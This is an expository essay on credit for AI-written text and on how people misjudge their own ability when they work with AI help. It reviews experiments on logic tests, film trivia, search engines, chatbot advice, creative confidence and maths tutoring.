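Whether someone who signs AI-written text claims too much depends on what an author is. One view is that the author is the person who decides what the text should say, judges the drafts and answers for the result. As Draxler and colleagues summarise them, the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors require an author to contribute significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis, draft the text or critically revise it, approve the final version and take responsibility for it. A researcher who used a chatbot for the first draft could still meet all of these criteria, but the chatbot couldn't, because it can't take responsibility. The journal *Nature* therefore doesn't allow authors to list such tools as co-authors and asks them to mention the tools in the methods section.

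The opposing view is that approving a text differs from producing it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a guide to using AI for research in information theory, considers a proof in which an AI supplied a key lemma, a smaller result that the main one depends on. The human authors may check every step, but "human verification does not change the origin of the argument." By the same reasoning, approving the middle of her report made Maria responsible for it but did not make her its writer.

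These positions are compatible as long as one concerns responsibility and the other concerns origin. They conflict over how much credit a person deserves for selecting text. Someone who picks one of three finished postcards has made a single choice, and it seems a stretch to call that writing. Someone who supplies a 150-word plot, however, has settled most of what happens in the story. Directing the AI therefore deserves more credit when it determines more of the content, and readers can't tell from a byline alone how much it determined.

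Users may not know how much they contributed to AI-assisted work. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, analysed 638 logs of people working with AI and traced who had introduced each requirement for the result. The models did only 11 to 26 percent of the goal-shaping but contributed a substantially larger share of the detailed requirements. When participants in a separate user study saw this kind of analysis, their ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. Kim and colleagues conclude that people misjudge their contributions. But participants may also have deferred to an official-looking analysis, so the size of the shift doesn't measure how wrong they had been.

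### Dividing credit and blame

Other people's judgments depend on similar details. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper, cites research showing that people assign credit based on the type and amount of the AI's contribution and whether the AI took the initiative. A chatbot that corrects Maria's percentages at her request would then get less credit than one that proposes a hardship fund unasked, even if the correction took more work.

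Blame seems to depend heavily on who carried out the act. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that told a person to make money, and the person independently decided to hack banks. In another version, the roles were reversed. Participants assigned more blame and causation to whichever did the hacking. If people judged writing in the same way, they would give the chatbot more credit than a user who only asked for a report. But the hacker in these stories also chose the crime, whereas a chatbot that follows a detailed outline makes far fewer of the decisions.

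A complete record of who contributed what would still leave some of these disputes open. *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that such a record can serve as evidence but can't determine who is responsible when an AI-shaped judgment causes harm, because responsibility depends on the duties and norms of the setting. Maria's chat log might show that the chatbot got a figure wrong and that she never checked it, but whether she is to blame depends on whether checking it was her job.

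## Estimating how well one did with AI help

Whether Maria should have checked the chatbot's figure depends partly on how likely it was to be wrong, which she had to judge without knowing the right figure. Anyone judging how well they did on a task with AI help has the same problem. Researchers can check such estimates most easily on tasks with right answers, so most of the evidence comes from test questions rather than reports or essays.

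### Twenty logic questions with ChatGPT

Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people in the United States 20 multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) appeared beside each question, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many of the 20 they had solved using the AI.

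Participants using AI solved 12.98 questions on average but believed they had solved 16.50, an overestimate of about 3.5 points, which the researchers round to 4. Their average score was also about 3.5 points higher than the 9.45 averaged by 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study.

Those earlier participants are an imperfect comparison, because another team had tested them several years before. Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 500 people, half of whom worked without AI, and analyzed the results of 452. In case people in the first experiment hadn't bothered to keep track of how they were doing, they also promised a 50-pence bonus for estimates close to the true score. Everyone received the bonus in the end.

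| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Experiment 2, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Experiment 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second experiment, the AI group scored 3.60 points higher than people working alone and estimated their scores 3.51 points higher, so they overestimated by 0.09 of a point less. On average, they allowed for the AI's help almost exactly. The claim that AI users overestimate more rests on the first experiment's comparison with the earlier participants, and the second experiment did not confirm it. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) suggests that the AI's seamless help created an illusion of competence, but people without AI overestimated themselves about as much.

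The promised bonus didn't visibly help. AI users who were promised it overestimated how well they did by slightly more than those who weren't, although the two groups were in separate experiments.

The AI may still have had some effect. Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked without AI but only 5 of the 250 who used it, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rush through a logic test without AI probably score badly, so excluding them may have raised the unaided group's average score.

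The AI also made the test easier, which on Moore and Healy's account should have reduced overestimation. The correlations in the paper imply that an unaided person who scored 13.3 would have guessed about 14.7, overestimating by only about 1.3 points. Comparing AI users with such a person overstates the AI's effect, because unaided people who score that high have often been lucky, and their guesses don't reflect that luck. The data are consistent with the AI adding between zero and about two and a half points of overestimation.

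People were about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones whether or not they used AI. The area under the curve was 0.62 for AI users and 0.61 for people working alone, where 0.5 is chance. AI users were more confident, averaging 86 out of 100 on right answers and 83 on wrong ones, compared with 78 and 73 for people working alone.

Other experiments disagree about whether AI worsens self-assessment. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports that people making diagnostic decisions matched their confidence to their accuracy best when they had no support. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and all five groups underestimated how well they did. The group without AI guessed too low by 0.93 questions and the group with ordinary AI access by 0.53, but the differences among the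 five groups were not significant.

### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves the most, while the best performers tended to underestimate themselves. They proposed that poor performers misjudge themselves because the skills needed to find a right answer are also needed to recognise one. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* explains that researchers usually look for this pattern by sorting people into quarters by score and comparing each quarter's average self-estimate with its average score.

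The same pattern can appear when nobody lacks insight. Suppose everyone in a group has the same skill and would score 10 out of 20 on an average day, but everyone is a little optimistic and guesses 12. Those who are unlucky and score 7 overestimate by 5, while those who are lucky and score 13 underestimate by 1. A researcher who sorted these people by score would find a Dunning-Kruger pattern, produced entirely by general optimism and regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be partly luck.

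*Skill and self-knowledge* describes this use of the same score both to sort people and to calculate their error as "double-dipping". The study avoided it by measuring skill on separate trials. It still found that less skilled people overestimated more, but traced this almost entirely to the performance scores rather than to differences in insight. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) points to the limits of the scale, since someone who scored 1 out of 20 has almost no room to underestimate.

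The LessWrong post *You're probably overestimating how well you understand* cites simulations that typically reproduce the pattern from just two assumptions. One is that people place themselves closer to the average than they are, which can be reasonable, as in Moore and Healy's explanation of quiz scores.

Defenders of the original explanation reply in the magazine The Psychologist that the effect shrinks somewhat but remains when researchers reduce measurement noise. They also cite *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), in which Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths tested about 4,000 people in each of two studies. The researchers showed that the pattern could result from people's prior beliefs about their ability alone, or from low performers being less able to tell whether they are right. Their data on grammar and logic supported a role for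 the second explanation. Critics and defenders largely agree that low scorers overestimate themselves the most, but disagree about why.

### Did the pattern disappear with AI?

Fernandes and colleagues took their logic questions and their first comparison group from Jansen and colleagues' work. To keep luck from creating a false pattern, their model treats a person's score and the person's estimate as two imperfect signs of one underlying skill, *θ*:

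chance of a right answer = Φ(*θ*)

chance implied by the person's estimate = Φ((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*)

Φ converts any number into a probability, and converts 0 into 0.5. The bias *b* raises or lowers everyone's estimate. When the noise *σ* is above 1, it pulls estimates towards 10 out of 20, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones too low. Fernandes and colleagues use the term "Dunning-Kruger effect" only if *b* is above 0 and *σ* is above 1.

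The table gives their middle estimates of *b* and *σ*. The last two columns apply the formula to two imaginary people whose skill would earn them 6 and 16 points on average, respectively.

| | *b* | *σ* | Guess at skill 6 | Guess at skill 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier participants, without AI | 0.23 | 1.78 | 8.7 | 14.5 |
| Experiment 1, with AI | 0.45 | 1.01 | 9.4 | 18.0 |
| Experiment 2, without AI | 0.75 | 1.53 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
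| Experiment 2, with AI | 0.63 | 1.13 | 10.7 | 18.1 |

Without AI, *σ* was clearly above 1 in both experiments. With AI, it could not be distinguished from 1, and Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the effect disappeared. This conclusion is less certain for the second experiment, because the plausible range for AI users ran from 0.93 to 1.36 and overlapped with the range for people without AI.

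Measured in points, low scorers still overestimated their scores by more. In the first experiment, the 110 lowest-scoring AI users overestimated by 4.5 points on average, and the 22 highest-scoring ones by 1.7. Dolan's statement that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts is therefore not true in points. Some of this difference is due to luck, which the model is meant to remove. But even the model's formula gives the weaker of the two imaginary AI users a larger overestimate, because the stronger one's score is closer to 20 and leaves less room to overestimate.

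The model also doesn't establish why the pattern occurs without AI. It assigns one value of *σ* to a whole group, so it can't show whether weak performers have less insight than strong ones. One would also expect a value above 1 if everyone sensibly hedged towards the middle.

The pattern probably faded because ChatGPT did so much of the work. In the first experiment, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. Differences between such similar scores are a poor measure of reasoning ability, so they can hardly be related to insight in the usual way. And if people judge themselves by their output, as Koch argues, similar output would lead to similar self-assessments. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have made people equally skilled while leaving them unaware of how well they did. They didn't test AI users' reasoning without the AI, so they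 can't tell whether good reasoners judge their AI-assisted work more accurately than poor reasoners do.

### AI literacy and self-assessment

At the end of the experiment, all participants in the first experiment and the AI users in the second rated their own knowledge of AI on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments. They didn't score better or worse than other people, but they guessed that their scores were higher. Self-rated skill in using AI, which the questionnaire also covered, had no significant relationship with overestimation.

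Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The experiments don't show that AI literacy causes overconfidence, because they measured how much people said they knew about AI. Someone who rates themselves generously on a logic test may also rate themselves generously on a questionnaire, whatever they know. And since participants filled in the questionnaire after the test, some may have decided that they understood AI well because they thought they had just used it well.

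The relationship is also weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the differences in overestimation between people. The correlation still gives employers and teachers a reason not to trust self-described AI experts to judge their own AI-assisted work accurately. To find out whether knowledge of AI itself makes people overconfident, researchers would have to test what participants know, or teach some of them about AI and compare them with the rest.

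### Misjudging oneself or misjudging the AI

Someone who pastes every question into ChatGPT and copies its answers will get the same score as ChatGPT. When asked how many questions they got right, they can only guess how accurate ChatGPT is. If they guess too high, they have misjudged ChatGPT's accuracy, not their own reasoning.

Many participants seem to have worked this way. Aalto University reports that most of them rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. The chat logs average 2.4 messages per question (11,944 messages for 4,920 questions), but about three quarters of the messages were near-copies of the test text. The average may be higher than the university's report suggests because some people pasted the same question twice or because a few heavy users raised it. Of the 246 participants, 145 said they had relied heavily on ChatGPT without critically checking its answers.

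Participants also overestimated ChatGPT. After the first experiment, they estimated that it would have solved 17.7 of the 20 questions on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. (Their estimates vary more than a scale from 0 to 20 allows, so a few people must have entered impossible numbers. But the average estimates were 17.7 and 18.0 in the two of the four score groups that show no sign of this problem.) Participants therefore overestimated the AI at least as much as they overestimated their own performance with its help.

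Participants were right that ChatGPT would do better without them. ChatGPT alone beat the average participant by 0.67 points in the first experiment and by 0.34 in the second. Over half of the participants beat ChatGPT's average, but this isn't strong evidence that they improved on its answers, because many of ChatGPT's own runs must have beaten that average too.

People without AI overestimated their scores just as much, so misjudging the AI can't be the whole explanation. Among those with AI, even the 53 participants who said they had worked out their own answers and used ChatGPT to check them, rather than copying, apparently overestimated by about 3 points. (The paper lists their average score as 10.5, but 53 whole-number scores can't average 10.5, so two rows of its table seem to have been swapped.) Probably some people misjudged the AI, some misjudged their own reasoning, and many did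 both.

The two errors need different remedies. Telling participants that ChatGPT gets about 68 percent of such questions right would correct most of the error among those who copied its answers, but would do much less for those who misjudged their own reasoning. A better model could also shrink the gap between estimated and actual scores without improving anyone's judgment. If the AI had solved 17 questions, participants who copied its answers and estimated their score at 17 would have been right. The version of GPT-4o in these experiments dates from May 2024, and newer models reason much better.

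### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI affects whether people answer a question at all. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong. Participants could leave a question blank or, unlike in the law test, say that they didn't know.

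In the first experiment, people in the AI condition could send each question to the model. In the second, third and fourth, they could ask to see one of its prerecorded answers, and in the fifth an answer appeared automatically. In the third, fourth and fifth experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for every right answer and lost 10 cents for every wrong one, with no penalty for "I don't know."

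| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
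| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without money at stake, people with AI access answered 9.2 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. Replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would not have lowered the share of right answers, so the AI must also have led people away from right answers they would otherwise have given.

Their confidence rose at the same time. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake.

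In the third experiment, where every question came with a reminder of the stakes, incentives made people say "I don't know" more often, by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted this increase. They had also predicted that AI access would weaken it, but the results did not support that. In all three experiments with money at stake, incentives also raised the accuracy of people with AI access, by 5 to 7 points. When people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, incentives made them ask for it less often. In the third experiment, for example, they asked for it on average on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

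Most of the AI's effect persisted despite the incentives, and it would have cost participants money. Answering a question earned money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50 percent. In the second experiment, people with AI access lost an average of about 6 cents per question and people without it lost about 1 cent, so both groups would have done better to say "I don't know" every time.

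Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide that they know enough to reply. The confidence ratings also fit a simpler explanation, in which the threshold stays the same and people wrongly believe that they have passed it. If answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, someone who is 73 percent sure should answer. On this explanation, people's mistake is trusting the AI's answer, not being reckless. The researchers leave open whether the cause is trust, a lower perceived cost of answering or the fluency of the text.

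They also argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. They had to rely on their general experience of chatbots, which may have been a fairly good guide to how chatbots do on film trivia. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

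### Why these are not everyday error rates

The accuracy of people with AI access depended heavily on the choice of questions. If people follow the AI on a share *f* of questions, and otherwise answer as well as they would alone, then

accuracy = *f* × AI's accuracy + (1 − *f*) × own accuracy

Suppose people follow an AI's answer 80 percent of the time and get 27.5 percent of questions right when they answer on their own. If the AI is always wrong, their accuracy falls to 5.5 percent. If it is right 90 percent of the time, their accuracy rises to 77.5 percent, even though they behave the same way. An experiment that fixes the AI's accuracy near zero can show how strongly people defer to it, but not how often deferring gives them a wrong answer in ordinary use.

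In these experiments, people seem to have deferred almost completely to the AI when no money was at stake. Only two of the 18 prerecorded answers contained a detail that the researchers accepted as correct (a green turtle and a white football shirt), so someone who copied every answer would have scored at most about 11 percent. The unpaid groups with AI access scored between 7 and 11 percent.

People might defer less on questions that matter to them, or after catching the AI in a few mistakes. Participants earned a base payment of 30 pence for answering questions about films many of them had probably never seen, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. They note that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" becomes equally rare when the AI is usually right.

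## Mistaking available help for one's own ability

Someone can know exactly how well they did with help and still misjudge how well they would do without it. To get from one figure to the other, they have to subtract the help, and they may subtract too little. Let *J* be a person's score with help and *h* the number of points the help added, so that alone they would score *J* − *h*. If they believe that these two figures are *J*′ and *h*′, then

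overestimation of unaided ability = (*J*′ − *J*) + (*h* − *h*′)

Fernandes and colleagues used their logic questions to measure the error in the first bracket. The second bracket is the help that a person received but didn't count. For the invented user who scored 15 with a chatbot and would have scored 9 alone, the first bracket was zero. The second was 4, because they counted only 2 of the 6 points the chatbot added. Someone who counts more help than they received will underestimate what they can do alone.

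### Search engines and the feeling of having known

In 2015, before chatbots became common, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments in which searching the internet made people think they knew more themselves. Some participants looked up explanations, for instance of how a zip works, while others answered such questions without the internet. They all then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated fields, which nobody had looked up. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches can't have taught them those answers.

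Such ratings are still ambiguous, because people who say they could explain how tornadoes form may mean, correctly, that they could look it up in ten seconds. Researchers can separate knowing an answer from being able to find it by asking people how many questions they would get right without the internet, and then testing them without it.

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. In the first, participants answered ten general-knowledge questions, either alone or with Google, and then filled in a scale of cognitive self-esteem, which Flanagin and Lew (2023) define as a person's rating of their own thinking, memory and ability to find information. Google users rated themselves higher on finding information, which was reasonable, but also on memory.

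One of the memory items, which The Psychologist quotes, is "I have a better memory than most people." It measures overplacement, which means rating oneself too high relative to others. Moore and Healy's students did this on easy quizzes even though they had no search engine, and Google makes a quiz easy. A higher rating on this item is therefore not clear evidence that people had overlooked Google's help.

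People's predictions of their own scores are better evidence. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes an experiment in which people took one quiz with or without Google, predicted their scores on another quiz without it, and then took that quiz. Those who had used Google predicted higher scores but did no better than the others.

Ward (2013), in *One with the Cloud*, a doctoral dissertation, explains how this could happen:

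1. A question gives someone the feeling that they know the answer, although they can't recall it at that moment.
2. Searching is quicker than trying to remember, so they search.
3. They recognise the answer when it appears.
4. They conclude that they knew it all along.

Users who get an answer immediately never find out whether they could have recalled it. Asking a friend or going to a library takes long enough to make it obvious where the answer came from.

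Ward tested this explanation by making people pause before they saw Google's answer. In one experiment, people who had to write down their own answer before searching were less confident in their abilities, and predicted lower scores on a future quiz, than people who searched straight away. In another experiment, Google's results took 25 seconds to appear. According to Texas McCombs' *We’re Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, people who used this slow version were not more confident in their own knowledge and did not predict higher scores. Both changes gave people a chance to notice that they didn't know the answer. Search speed can't explain both results, because the people who wrote an answer first still used Google at full speed.

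Some of Ward's other results fit the explanation less well. Using Google had no effect on people's judgments after easy questions, as one would expect if they knew most of the answers anyway. But after hard questions, Google users still predicted higher scores on similar questions, although few can have felt that they knew the answers. They may have expected another good score because they had just had one.

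In another experiment, Ward told some people who had answered questions without Google that they had got 8 out of 10 right. Those who believed it were as confident in their memory as Google users, which again suggests that people judge themselves by their score. But people who already trusted their memory were probably more likely to believe the feedback.

After answering 50 questions, people who had used Google were also more likely than those who had used Wikipedia to claim that they had known an answer they had found online. Ward suggests that the context on a Wikipedia page reminds readers that the knowledge is somebody else's.

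### How well the finding holds up

*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, so what they learned from the explanations can't account for the difference.

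Other support is weaker. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Modeling Changes in Individuals’ Cognitive Self-Esteem*, had 164 students rate their cognitive self-esteem with and without access to search tools, and the ratings were higher with access. They also describe an experiment by Hamilton and Yao in which Google users rated themselves higher than people who had to answer without it and people given no instructions either way. A higher total score proves little by itself, because the scale includes the ability to find information, which a search tool does improve.

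*Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) confirmed that people who have just searched online are more likely to search again, but found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. The effect may be smaller than the early experiments suggested, or depend on details of the task. Akgun and Toker also mention a study by Kahn and Martinez that found no difference in cognitive self-esteem, but it compared Snapchat messages with text messages, so it hardly counts against an effect of search engines.

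People may overrate their own knowledge even without searching. *Too humble for words* describes evidence that when people have internet access, they rate their ability to answer factual questions without it more highly. They also think they can explain a natural phenomenon better after hearing that experts understand it, and they rate their understanding of psychiatric disorders higher when they believe that society understands these disorders. Nobody in these cases has to see an answer and recognise it, so Ward's four steps can't be the only source of the illusion. People seem to treat available knowledge as partly theirs. If so, Maria could overrate what she knows about rent law just because she has a chatbot on her phone.

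### Help that comes late or on request

*Harder Than You Think*, a 2021 paper by Fisher and Daniel Oppenheimer, extends the question from search engines to outside help in general. In eight experiments, 2,440 people from the online platform Mechanical Turk worked on tasks that tested factual knowledge, memory for experiences, or problem solving. They judged themselves more accurately when help came after a delay or they had to choose it.

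A delay probably works because it lets people see how they do alone. Someone who is stuck on a problem for half a minute before a hint appears learns something about their unaided ability. If the hint comes with the problem, they have to guess how they would have done without it.

People deciding whether to ask for help also have to judge whether they can manage without it, and they can later remember asking. Someone who asked for help on six questions out of ten can work out that they might have got about four right alone. They can't work this out if help arrives automatically on all ten, including those they could have answered alone.

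Another possible explanation is that people who have to ask for help use less of it. Suppose people always mistake half of the help they receive for their own ability. If help adds 6 points, they will overestimate themselves by 3, but if it adds 2 points, they will overestimate by only 1. Their self-assessment would be more accurate even though they were no more aware of the help. A fair comparison therefore needs equal amounts of help in both groups.

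Having to ask for help doesn't protect people from bad help. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, access to an AI whose answers were mostly wrong made people far more confident, even when they saw its answers only if they asked. They could have remembered every request and still not realised that the answers were wrong. In the formula, choosing when to ask should reduce the error about *h* but may not change the error about *J*.

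### Does a chatbot have the same effect?

A chatbot is almost as fast as a search engine, but people talk to it as they would to a friend. Ward's explanation therefore doesn't settle whether users will mistake the chatbot's knowledge for their own.

*Mind or Machine?* tested this with digital agents that people question in conversation. In the first of two experiments, using an agent to find information did not raise people's ratings of their own minds, whereas using a search engine does. In the second, a humanised agent may even have lowered those ratings, compared with a less human one or with thinking alone. The paper concludes that conversation seems to clarify the boundary between one's own knowledge and outside knowledge.

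This fits the idea that people notice outside help more easily when it seems to come from somebody else. But people may also feel less clever when they compare themselves with a humanlike agent that knows every answer. That could make them less confident without making them any better at telling which knowledge was theirs. The paper cites work on Siri, Google's voice search and IBM's Watson Assistant, and its results may not carry over to a chatbot that drafts whole reports.

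In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied a task closer to Maria's. Participants wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before and after each plan, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the study began in early 2024, gave advice in a separate panel beside the plan.

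In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to request the advice, and they requested it for 81 percent of the events. Those who requested it gained confidence in the AI, while those who declined gained more confidence in themselves. But those who declined were already surer of themselves at the start, so the advice may not explain the difference.

The second study therefore randomly assigned about half of its 300 participants to receive advice for the second and third events. Nobody received advice for the first and fourth. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice increased people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. The result is clear for confidence in the AI but more complicated for self-confidence. The table shows the approximate effects of advice, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings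 were spread. "Starting confidence" means confidence in oneself in the middle column and confidence in the AI in the last.

| Starting confidence | Effect on confidence in oneself | Effect on confidence in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | +0.11 | +0.38 |
| Average | 0.00 | +0.24 |
| One standard deviation above average | −0.11 | +0.10 |

Advice slightly raised the confidence of people who had doubted themselves and slightly lowered that of people who had been sure of themselves. It made no difference to people who started with average confidence. Perhaps a detailed plan reassured the doubtful and showed the confident what they had forgotten. The evidence for this pattern is thin, since it only just reached statistical significance.

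People whose plans were more similar to the AI's advice ended up more confident in both themselves and the AI. The relationship was more than twice as strong for confidence in the AI, so they did not credit only themselves. However, the researchers had assigned people to receive advice, not to follow it, so those who followed it closely may already have differed from the others.

These ratings also don't show whether anyone overestimated their unaided ability. Someone who reports being confident in planning an event with advice may correctly believe that the advice improved the plan. The ratings before the fourth event are more informative, because everyone was about to plan it alone. At that point, people who had received advice were no more confident in themselves than people who had not. By contrast, Ward's participants who had used Google expected to do better on a quiz without it than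 those who had not used it.

The separate, labelled panel may have helped people distinguish the AI's contribution from their own. But the tasks also differed. Ward's participants had just done well on a quiz with Google's help, whereas a plan for a camping trip has no obvious score from which people could infer their ability. The difference in results may therefore be due more to the task than to whether people used a search engine or a chatbot.

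The advice did affect the plans, even if it didn't affect self-confidence. People who received it covered 56 percent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44 percent for people who worked alone. But the researchers had secretly removed three important steps from the advice, and people who received it included only 18 percent of those, compared with 25 percent for people who worked alone. People who received advice and judged their planning by the length of their plan would have missed that they were thinking of fewer of the removed steps themselves.

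### Feeling more creative than an AI

AI can also raise people's opinion of themselves without helping them. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports experiments with 6,801 people on how they react to creative work they believe an AI made. In each of the seven main experiments, everyone in a given condition saw the same work, but some read that an AI had made it and others that another survey participant had. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could do better.

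| What participants saw | "Made by an AI" | "Made by a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Story, final experiment | 5.36 | 4.37 |
| Factual text, final experiment | 3.05 | 3.03 |

The poem was by Robert Frost, but people were more confident that they could outdo it when they thought an AI had written it. Reich and Teeny explain this by social comparison. People judge their ability by looking at others, so they would feel more capable when comparing themselves with an author they thought weaker. For the creative work, participants told that the author was an AI rated the author's ability lower, on average, than those told it was a person. In the formula, *h* is zero because participants received no help.

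The explanation also accounts for the result with the factual text, a short paragraph about rain. The two groups rated its author's ability about equally, at 5.04 out of 7 for the supposed AI and 5.19 for the supposed person, so comparing oneself with the AI was no more flattering than comparing oneself with the person. For the story, the average ratings were 2.80 for the AI and 3.56 for the person. The explanation predicts that the effect would reverse if people came to think that AI wrote better stories than other people. In two additional experiments, participants were indeed less confident after reading about an AI with more emotional depth or authenticity.

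Someone who says "I could do better than this" may have a low opinion of the joke or a high opinion of themselves. Reich and Teeny therefore asked people in the cartoon experiment to write their own caption and rate how funny it was. Those who had seen a caption labelled as AI-written rated their own at 3.52, compared with 3.16 in the other group, so the effect seems to be partly about how people see themselves. Three raters who didn't know which label each writer had seen found the two groups' captions about equally funny, at 1.92 and 1.98.

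The main experiments had no group that saw no example, so seeing a good joke by another person may have lowered people's confidence, rather than the AI label raising it. Either way, the label affected what people did. After reading the story, 23.5 percent of those who attributed it to an AI were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5 percent of those who attributed it to a person. This may help people who would otherwise never start.

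### What to expect from different AI tools

These findings lead to different predictions for different tools, even if the same language model runs all of them. A chat window keeps the AI's words apart from the user's, while autocomplete puts them in the user's sentence. The separation should help users keep track of what the AI contributed, so people should overestimate their unaided ability more after using autocomplete. But it also makes it easier for users to compare the AI's writing with their own. Maria might correctly remember that the chatbot wrote the middle of her report, find it dull, and conclude that she is a better writer than she is.

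Delay should help only if people use it to try the task themselves. A chatbot that takes twenty seconds to answer gives Maria time to think of her own recommendation, but she may spend it reading email. Writing down a rough answer before sending the question should work better, as it did for Ward's participants, and doesn't require a slow chatbot.

Tools that wait for a request should leave users with a better idea of how much help they received than tools that offer help unasked. As Fisher points out, Google often completes people's queries and displays an answer before they click on anything. Asking a chatbot still requires a decision, but someone who sends it every question out of habit no longer considers whether they need help, and so loses most of the benefit of having to ask.

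*Mind or Machine?* found that conversational agents lead people to overestimate their own ability less than search engines do, even though chatbots give a finished, readable answer instead of a list of pages. This suggests that the presence of a visible partner can outweigh the effect of getting an answer easily. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same AI answers while varying whether they appear in a chat window or inside the participant's own text, and whether they appear at once or after the participant has tried the question. Participants would then predict their score on similar questions without the AI, and take the test.

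## Feeling that one has learned, and performing without the AI

Practising with an AI can change both how well people perform alone and how well they think they can perform alone. These effects are separate, so evidence that people perform worse once the AI is gone doesn't show that they fail to notice, though the two claims often appear together. Suppose someone would otherwise estimate their unaided score accurately. If AI use lowers both the score and the estimate by 5 points, they have learned less and know it, whereas if it raises only the estimate, they overestimate their ability but perform as well as they would have anyway.

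An exam without AI is enough to test the first claim. To test the second, researchers must also ask people how well they think they did. Researchers didn't do this in many of the experiments cited for both claims.

### Two chatbots in maths lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards the students' grades.

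Each class practised in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor version of the same chatbot, which was given the correct solutions and common mistakes in a hidden prompt and instructed to give hints but never the full answer. The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

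| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the plain chatbot than with books alone, and 127 percent higher with the tutor. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower (5.4 points out of 100) than those who had used neither, while the tutor made no significant difference. A simpler comparison of averages, which the researchers had planned in advance, gave a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11 percent.

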